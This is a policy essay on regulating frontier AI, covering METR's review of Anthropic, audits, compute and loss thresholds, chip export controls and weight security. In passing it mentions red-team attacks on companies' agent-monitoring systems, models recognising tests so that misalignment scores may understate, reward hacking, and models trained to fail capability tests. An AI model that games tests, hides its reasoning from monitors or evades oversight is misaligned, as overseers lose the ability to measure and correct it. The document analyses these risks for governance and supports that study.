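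An index of test scores gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain overall and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. These estimates are precise enough for a public warning but perhaps not for a legal limit. If a rule prohibited a company from more than doubling its earlier rate of progress, Anthropic could argue for 1.3 and a regulator for 3, both within METR's range.

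Vague thresholds also make compliance harder to audit. Anthropic's safety policy refers to "dramatic acceleration", and in a comment quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on the report and the policy, that the company had already passed that point. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. An auditor would have had to decide what "dramatic" meant before deciding whether the company had complied.

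The public can check very little of the evidence behind METR's report to Anthropic. The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers how much access it had, that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on that evidence, but not what the evidence was. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

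Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second concern is a good reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but not from a government. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential accounts without publishing them. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

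Heavy redaction isn't inevitable either. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report said so. How much the public can see seems to depend on the subject. A company can describe weaknesses in its oversight of agents without revealing how it trains its models, but it is much harder to explain why its research is speeding up without revealing that.

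METR's independence matters more when outsiders can't check its evidence. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," which nobody could have discovered from the public version alone.

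METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's conduct was much better than that of the auditors in Gujarat, who often reported what their clients wanted. But Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, and a company that disliked METR's findings could stop inviting it. In its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR also warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

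### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed evaluators with access like an employee's. METR's investigation was separate from this. McCandlish said the work with METR had begun well before the promise, but called the work a good illustration of why evaluators are useful.

The main difference is who decides what to look at. METR had a defined question and asked for relevant data, and in a few cases Anthropic judged the data too sensitive to share. An employee can drop into a meeting, read a discussion about a cancelled test and ask why it was cancelled. An outsider with the same freedom could notice a problem that nobody had thought to include in the terms of reference.

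So far the companies have delivered less than that. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, praises them for letting evaluators in but says the promise "has not entirely survived contact with reality". Even a company with nothing to hide about safety has intellectual property to protect, and deciding what an outsider may see is expensive and annoying. These seem like practical problems more than bad faith, but because the promise is voluntary, each company decides how hard to try to solve them.

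The worry about secrets has some basis. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported two security incidents from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But an organisation with evaluators in every major laboratory would be an attractive target for spies, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would also have to set a standard for protecting what they learn.

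### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will be mandatory. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended. It compares the new duty to one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit.

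A process can work as intended and still miss the danger if the company's tests are weak. Yearly audits are also slow for an industry in which companies release several models a year, so auditors will often examine decisions about models that have already been replaced. The delay matters less for catching a dishonest company, because a false record is still false months later, but it matters a lot for dangerous releases, because an audit can't prevent one that has already happened.

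There is no agreed way yet to audit the safety of frontier AI. Financial auditors compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, so two competent auditors should reach much the same view. AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules, including AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations (METR, 2025). AEF-1 would help a regulator reject an auditor with a conflict of interest or too little access, but it doesn't set a threshold for judging a model unsafe.

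### What an auditor can check now

How much an audit can establish depends on the claim the auditor has to check.

| Claim | How an auditor would check it | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran the tests it promised | Compare the framework with dated test logs, model versions and release decisions | Yes, with access to the records |
| It reported the incidents it had to | Search logs and internal messages, and interview staff | Mostly, if the company kept complete logs |
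| Its model weights are well protected | Review who has access, and hire specialists to try to steal them | Largely, though with less confidence against a hostile state |
| Its monitoring catches agents that misbehave | Spend weeks trying to get past it | Partly: failures are informative, but success doesn't prove there are no gaps |
| Its risk report follows from the evidence | Have experts read the unredacted version | Partly, as a matter of judgement |
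| The model is safe | No accepted method | No |

Security is probably the best place for a binding standard. For decades, specialists have tested computer networks by attacking them, and the results don't depend on a theory of how AI models work. The same approach has been useful for testing how AI companies monitor their own agents. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system, and in October researchers from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which the companies could then fix. A law could require a test like this every year and set a deadline for repairs.

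Regulators can also reasonably enforce rules about records, even though a record can't show that a model is safe. Suppose a statute required a company to state before testing which result would stop a release, to test the exact version it planned to release, and to keep the raw results. An auditor could then repeat a random sample of the tests without warning. The company could still choose weak tests, but it could no longer skip them, change the pass mark afterwards or quietly test a different model. OpenAI's dispute with The Midas Project was about what OpenAI's framework had promised, and a rule like this would have left much less of that open to dispute.

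Somebody still has to choose the test result that stops a release. Engineers set a similar limit for boilers without perfect knowledge, requiring extra steel to allow for what they didn't know. The American boiler code, first published in 1915, began with a safety factor of about 5, and engineers reduced it to 4 and then 3.5 over the following decades as steel and inspection improved. A legislature could do the same for frontier AI by blocking models well short of the point at which experts think they become dangerous.

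A wide safety margin helps only if the measurement rises and falls at least roughly with the danger. Boilermakers knew that more steel made a boiler stronger, and they had a long record of explosions to learn from. But a regulator who demands a score half as high on a biology benchmark doesn't know whether that halves the risk, barely changes it or just encourages companies to build models that do badly on the benchmark. For laboratory biology, repeated trials might establish the link between score and risk within a few years. This will be harder for loss of control, because the measurement has to work on a model that may recognise that it is being tested.

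## Which number should decide what a law covers

A law can't be limited to dangerous models if nobody can measure how dangerous a model is. Legislators have instead relied mainly on training compute, which they can count. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below 10^26.

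### Why legislators count operations

A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Engineers estimate the amount with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the parameters in that part count. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. At realistic efficiency, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations would take 29,000 of them 100 days.

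An official can check a figure like that against chip orders and cloud bills without understanding how the model works. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, few of which can spend about $100 million on one training run.

In the EU, a model that reaches 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risks. The company must tell the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, and it can change the threshold without a new law. California's law includes the threshold in its definition of a frontier model, so only the legislature can change it.

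### The argument in 2024 and what followed

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in July 2024. Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small models were outperforming much larger ones only a year or two old because of better data and training methods. Developers could also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it run longer before answering, neither of which adds to its training compute. Hooker wanted thresholds to be updated as the field changes and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

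Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute was a crude proxy for risk, but thought it was the best first filter available. They would use it to pick out models for a closer look, and then use tests to decide which precautions those models need.

OpenAI's next models supported Hooker's argument. The company released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, in February 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. GPT-5 followed that summer. If it had followed the pattern of earlier generations, it would have needed around 10^27 operations of pretraining, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that it used less than GPT-4.5. Chips were scarce, and researchers had found ways to improve a model that took less compute than making it bigger.

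Anthropic's chief science officer provided stronger evidence in December 2026, disclosing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates had generally been too high. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to stay under the legal threshold, and it had reason to reduce training costs anyway.

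Heim and Koessler's idea of using a compute threshold as a filter still works for companies. Each leading developer has presumably trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, so the threshold identifies the right firms. It is much worse at identifying the right models, which matters because of how California wrote its law.

### What SB 53 leaves out

Under SB 53, a single model above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer. Nearly every duty in the law also refers to "frontier models", meaning models above that threshold. The company must apply its safety framework to these models and publish a report when it releases a new one or substantially modifies an old one. The quarterly summaries cover internal use of frontier models, and every kind of critical safety incident involves one. The ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines in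 terms of frontier models. The main exception is the protections for employees, which depend mostly on who the employer is.

Suppose a large developer has one model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and a newer, more capable one that took 8 × 10^25. SB 53 requires a framework and a report for the older model, but the company could release the newer one without either. If the company lost control of the newer model and people died, SB 53 would not require it to tell the state.

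Most of Anthropic's 2026 models seem to be in this position. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, says Anthropic has clarified that its figures already include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success). California counts both, so leaving them out can't explain why the models fall below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" still allows the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be over it. If they are, Anthropic is still a frontier developer. It also publishes safety reports on its smaller models, so the public has lost nothing yet, but SB 53 wouldn't stop it from dropping those reports.

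Distillation could widen the gap, because a small model trained on a very large model's answers acquires much of the large model's knowledge. Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, the count should include compute used to generate such training data. California's definition doesn't mention that compute, so a company could argue that only the small model's own training counts.

### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

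Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take:

- 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations in a year
- 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations in two years

A developer could then match that model after about 15 months without reaching the EU's threshold. After about two and a half years, it could do so within the 10^24 limit of MIRI's proposed treaty, unless the treaty had also slowed research. Nobody knows the rate precisely. If efficiency only triples each year, getting below the EU's threshold would take about 25 months instead of 15. The same trend is a concern for international agreements that rely on tracking chips, because enforcing them would require finding ever smaller secret projects.

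If a legislature lowered its threshold every year to keep up, the law would soon cover people who pose little danger and can't employ a compliance department. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 2.8 × 10^24 would cost about $2.8 million, which many startups and some university groups could afford. California's revenue condition would protect most of them from the heavier duties, but then revenue, rather than compute, would largely decide who is covered.

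### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits that would depend on the model itself rather than on the effort that went into it. The proposal, in OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, bases the limits partly on pretraining loss.

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. To find its loss, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then they calculate:

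loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

Suppose the model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 per cent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki also calls this measure log-perplexity.

On OpenAI's main test text, drawn from its internal codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could usefully reason step by step. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent across these models, which seems modest given how much more the later ones could do.

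Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Developers would stop at an agreed limit until they reached a milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki considers this urgent because AI itself may discover many better pretraining methods in quick succession, perhaps as soon as 2027.

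A limit based on loss has a large advantage over one based on compute. A limit set at a loss of 0.76 still covers a model that reaches that loss with a tenth of the usual compute, so better algorithms don't help a developer avoid the limit. A developer can also check the loss repeatedly during training and stop before crossing the limit, without waiting to test a finished model.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one company splits a page into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. Another company splits the same page into 200 tokens and its model averages 0.95, for a total of 190. The second model predicted the page better, although its loss per token is higher. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes solves this, and Microsoft's AI chief,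 Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested doing so.

The companies would also need to agree on the test text. According to thezvi, Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison was possible only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same private test text. A regulator would need text that no company had trained on, and would have to replace it if it leaked.

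Loss also can't fall below a certain floor, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. OpenAI expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger jumps in ability. A limit that seems cautious today, such as 0.02 below the best current model's loss, might therefore allow a much bigger jump in ability later.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that loss alone would be a poor limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

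| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three, so its loss is lower, but it scores below o1 and o3 on ability. If the industry had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. A limit meant to stop o3 but allow GPT-4o would have had to fall between 0.902 and 0.904.

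*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to indicate the least it can do, but not the most.

These numbers are convincing evidence against a limit based on loss alone. They are less convincing against Pachocki's proposal, since he listed the same weakness and suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements". A limit that stopped GPT-4.5 might also have been more useful than it looks, because it would have stopped whatever OpenAI later built on that model. Reinforcement learning turned a model with GPT-4o's loss into a much stronger one, and it could presumably have done the same for GPT-4.5.

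Kaplan's clearest examples also come from a period when pretraining was barely improving. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change in loss in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. A limit on loss would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025 but caught much of what happened in 2026, the year that alarmed both companies. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

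### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it for control. He had British monetary policy in mind, but the idea, now called Goodhart's law, applies to almost any number that people have a reason to change. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Kaplan used it to explain why a loss limit would be easy to manipulate.

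Until now, companies have had no reason to keep their models' loss high, because lowering it made the models better. Under a limit of 0.70, a company would want as much ability as possible from a model that scores 0.71. The record of o1 and o3 shows that it could get this by stopping pretraining just above the limit and spending the remaining money on reinforcement learning. Companies would still comply with the limit, but loss would become an increasingly poor measure of what models can do.

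This could make models more dangerous as well as harder to measure. A model trained by reinforcement can learn to get the reward without doing the task, especially if the training exercises are badly designed. In Anthropic's recent automated tests, models with more pretraining showed somewhat less misaligned behaviour. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. That fits Kaplan's worry about pushing companies towards smaller base models, but larger models are also better at detecting tests, so their scores may understate how misaligned they are.

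A company could also cheat outright by making a model slightly less confident in all its predictions. If the model gave a correct token a probability of 45 per cent instead of 50, the loss for that token would rise from 0.69 to 0.80, but the model would still rank the possible next tokens in the same order and be just as capable. An auditor could detect this fairly easily with access to the model, but not from the reported number alone.

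Capability scores have the same weakness. A company that wanted to stay under a limit on the Epoch index could train its model to fail some of the tests, or test it without tools that customers will later give it. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval of about 152 to 158, so nobody could be certain whether the model exceeded a limit of 155.

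Tests also stop distinguishing between models once scores get close to the maximum. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was a standard measure of AI in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 per cent unless it has learned the answer key. A law written that year to cover models scoring over 95 per cent would never have applied to any model. Epoch's index largely avoids this problem by combining many tests, but someone has to keep adding harder ones, and the legal threshold would then depend on which tests they chose.

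### Other ways to draw the line

Some triggers describe the company instead of the model, in keeping with the case for regulating large developers as institutions.

| Trigger | Known in advance? | Hard to game? | Tracks danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the planned run | Fairly, though distillation may not count | Loosely, and less each year |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, from smaller runs | Only if auditors can test the model | Partly, but misses gains from later training |
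| Capability score | No, except as a forecast | Only if outsiders run the tests | Best of these, as far as the tests go |
| Research spending | Yes, from budgets | Fairly, with clear accounting rules | Loosely, and misses cheap breakthroughs |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes, if affiliates count | Hardly at all |
| Naming companies | Yes | Yes, for the companies named | Depends on who chooses them |

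Revenue is easy to verify, but a company with no sales could train a very large model and still avoid most of SB 53's duties. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence without selling any products along the way. A test based on research spending would cover such a company, which is the main reason to prefer spending to revenue.

Naming companies in a statute would be the simplest method, but the legislature would have to pass another law whenever a new company caught up. A named company could also challenge the law as a bill of attainder, a legislative punishment without trial, which the US Constitution prohibits. TikTok made that argument against the 2024 law that named it, and lost. Letting an agency choose the companies is more flexible, but a court can overturn its choices. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of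 regulators choose large non-bank companies for closer supervision. The insurer MetLife sued, and a judge cancelled its designation in 2016.

The right number depends on what the law does with it. If passing a threshold only means that a company has to keep records and admit inspectors, covering the wrong company does fairly little harm. Spending or revenue would be good enough, with a compute threshold added to cover a smaller company that attempts a very large training run. The duties could then apply to all of a covered company's general-purpose models, with a short form for the weak ones, so that a capable model wouldn't be exempt because it was cheap to train.

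A number used to stop a training run or a release has to track danger much more closely, and no single number does. Kaplan would combine a capability score with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. This proposal partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but hadn't named a concrete alternative. But the combination also needs limits, and somebody would have to decide what happens when the measures disagree.

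Loss may still be worth including in the combination. Kaplan accepts that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. This was one of Pachocki's reasons for watching loss. A fall in loss could therefore trigger new tests of monitoring before the company continues, even if loss isn't reliable enough to serve as the limit.

The California Department of Technology's first yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The department could propose a lower threshold, a spending test, or a definition that covers every general-purpose model a large developer makes. The legislature would have to pass any change, because the department can only make recommendations.

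## Which parts of AI development a law can reach

Building a frontier AI model takes chips, ideas and skilled staff, and it produces a file that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run. A government can seize chips, but it can't take back an idea or a model file that has spread. How far a law can control the chips, ideas, staff or file depends mostly on whether officials can see and count them, whether only a few people or companies hold them, whether they can move abroad or be replaced, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

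### Chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest part to control. An advanced AI chip is a physical object with a serial number, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Completing a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take 29,000 Nvidia H100s. These would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes, so they are hard to hide. The supply of chips also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns.

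Buyers who can't get these chips have poor substitutes. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Chips also age quickly, so a government that allowed too many sales last year can partly correct the mistake by refusing licences for the next generation.

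The United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it doesn't always want to block these exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chinese companies have still used many of the newer chips, which remained off limits.

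### How restricted chips get through

Smuggling often begins with a legal sale to a third country. In autumn 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of a California company with sending more than $300 million of hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore, when exports to neither country required a licence (Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026)). In a larger case, involving about $2.5 billion of servers, Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the alleged smugglers used a hair dryer to peel labels off real Nvidia servers and stuck them on dummies to fool compliance officers, a swap that an inspector who checked only the labels would have missed.

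Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on the number and size of dealers inside the country.

Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Indictments and news investigations allege the smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all those allegations were true, the total would be about 375,000 if investigators had detected 80 per cent of the trade, and 3 million if they had detected 10 per cent. Epoch considered detection rates across that range and also allowed for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. According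 to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a nonfactor" and says the diversion found in recent court cases was less than half of one per cent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. Epoch's central estimate for smuggling is only 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the trade can be minor for Nvidia and still matter a great deal to China.

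Some of the best evidence of which chips trained a model comes from the model itself. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of those numbers survive in the finished weights. The research group Unemployment Labs searched for the hardware that would reproduce them, and its method correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed them. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026) reports that six open-weight models from four Chinese companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow companies to ship to China.

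That test can identify a chip but not its location. Some of the developers may have rented Blackwells in another country, which was generally legal at the time.

### The rule on remote access

Since November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has needed a licence to buy advanced American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, confirmed this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the same subsidiary could usually rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owned. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and counts remote access as one of the two largest sources.

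BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or about 20 other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 of them.

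At realistic efficiency, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule should therefore prevent a Chinese company from training a very large model in one foreign data centre without a licence. But the same chips could repeat the run that produced DeepSeek-R1 in about five months.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how the rule addresses some obvious workarounds. Data centres that pool their computing power count as one. Suppliers must ask a data centre what checks it makes on its customers' ownership, and if the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).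 Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face limits on future supplies (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for some American companies.

American officials have few direct powers over a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Their leverage comes from the data centre's need for more Nvidia chips, and would weaken if Huawei's chips became good enough to replace them.

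The US rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may be vulnerable in court if a data-centre operator challenges it. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised cloud companies that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority under existing law.

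### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains why this is difficult now. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and much of that trade happens outside the United States. CSET reviewed five kinds of check and found that only two, sending an inspector and having the chip answer a signal, were secure, accurate, repeatable and possible to verify.

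The signal method, called ping-based verification, relies on the speed of light. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

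Pinging a chip to check its location is only as reliable as the chip's own security, because a smuggler could copy its secret key to a device in Singapore and have that device answer. A chip that stops replying could also be broken or switched off. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET would still use a few inspectors to follow up suspicious signals.

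The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia didn't respond to the report.

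The draft bill also allows weaker methods. The Commerce Department could accept a company's own written attestation instead of a check on the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, so a data centre could prepare for them. The experiment in Gujarat, where engineers repeated pollution readings without warning, suggests that surprise matters.

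Even perfect tracking wouldn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American bank or training a model for a Chinese company. The location check therefore works best together with the remote-access rule's checks on customers.

Congress was close to passing the bill in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The Match Act may matter most in the long run, since chipmaking machines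 are far fewer than chips and much harder to smuggle.

### Algorithms and know-how

A better training method can fit in a few pages or in one person's memory, so officials can't count copies of it or stop it at a border. Eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, in 2017, and all of them had left the company by 2023. California law generally prevents employers from stopping staff from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law can punish an engineer who takes confidential files, but the engineer will still remember which methods worked.

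Knowing that a capability is possible is sometimes enough for another developer to reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept much of the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and published a description of how it had trained it.

Companies can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in a November report, written with the House's select committee on China, that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. An April White House memo called such efforts "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure,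 censorship risks*. A government can punish the companies involved, and an American developer can close suspicious accounts. But any answer good enough to sell is also useful for training, so developers can't prevent distillation completely unless they stop selling access.

Governments have tried to control technical knowledge before. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. The rules didn't cover books, so in 1995 supporters of the encryption program PGP had its source code printed as a book, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the pages back into a working program. The government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

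China's draft export controls of October 2026 seem to allow for this difficulty. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it doesn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Open-source exports would need only a simplified licence.

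The draft therefore concentrates on transfers that officials can see, such as a contract to install a model in a foreign data centre. It could slow the spread of unpublished methods, especially if companies need permission to share them with foreign partners. It can't contain a method once it is published. Foreign companies could also still distil Chinese models through hosted access, which the draft leaves open.

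### Security of model weights

A frontier company's weights are much easier to guard than its ideas. They are stored in a file on known computers, and the company has commercial reasons to protect them. But the file is small for something so valuable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours.

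If the company limited each connection out of the secure network to one megabit per second, copying the same file over a single connection would take about three months, which would give somebody time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits on outgoing data for this reason. An inspector could test the limit by trying to move a large harmless file out of the network and checking whether the limit works and whether an alarm goes off.

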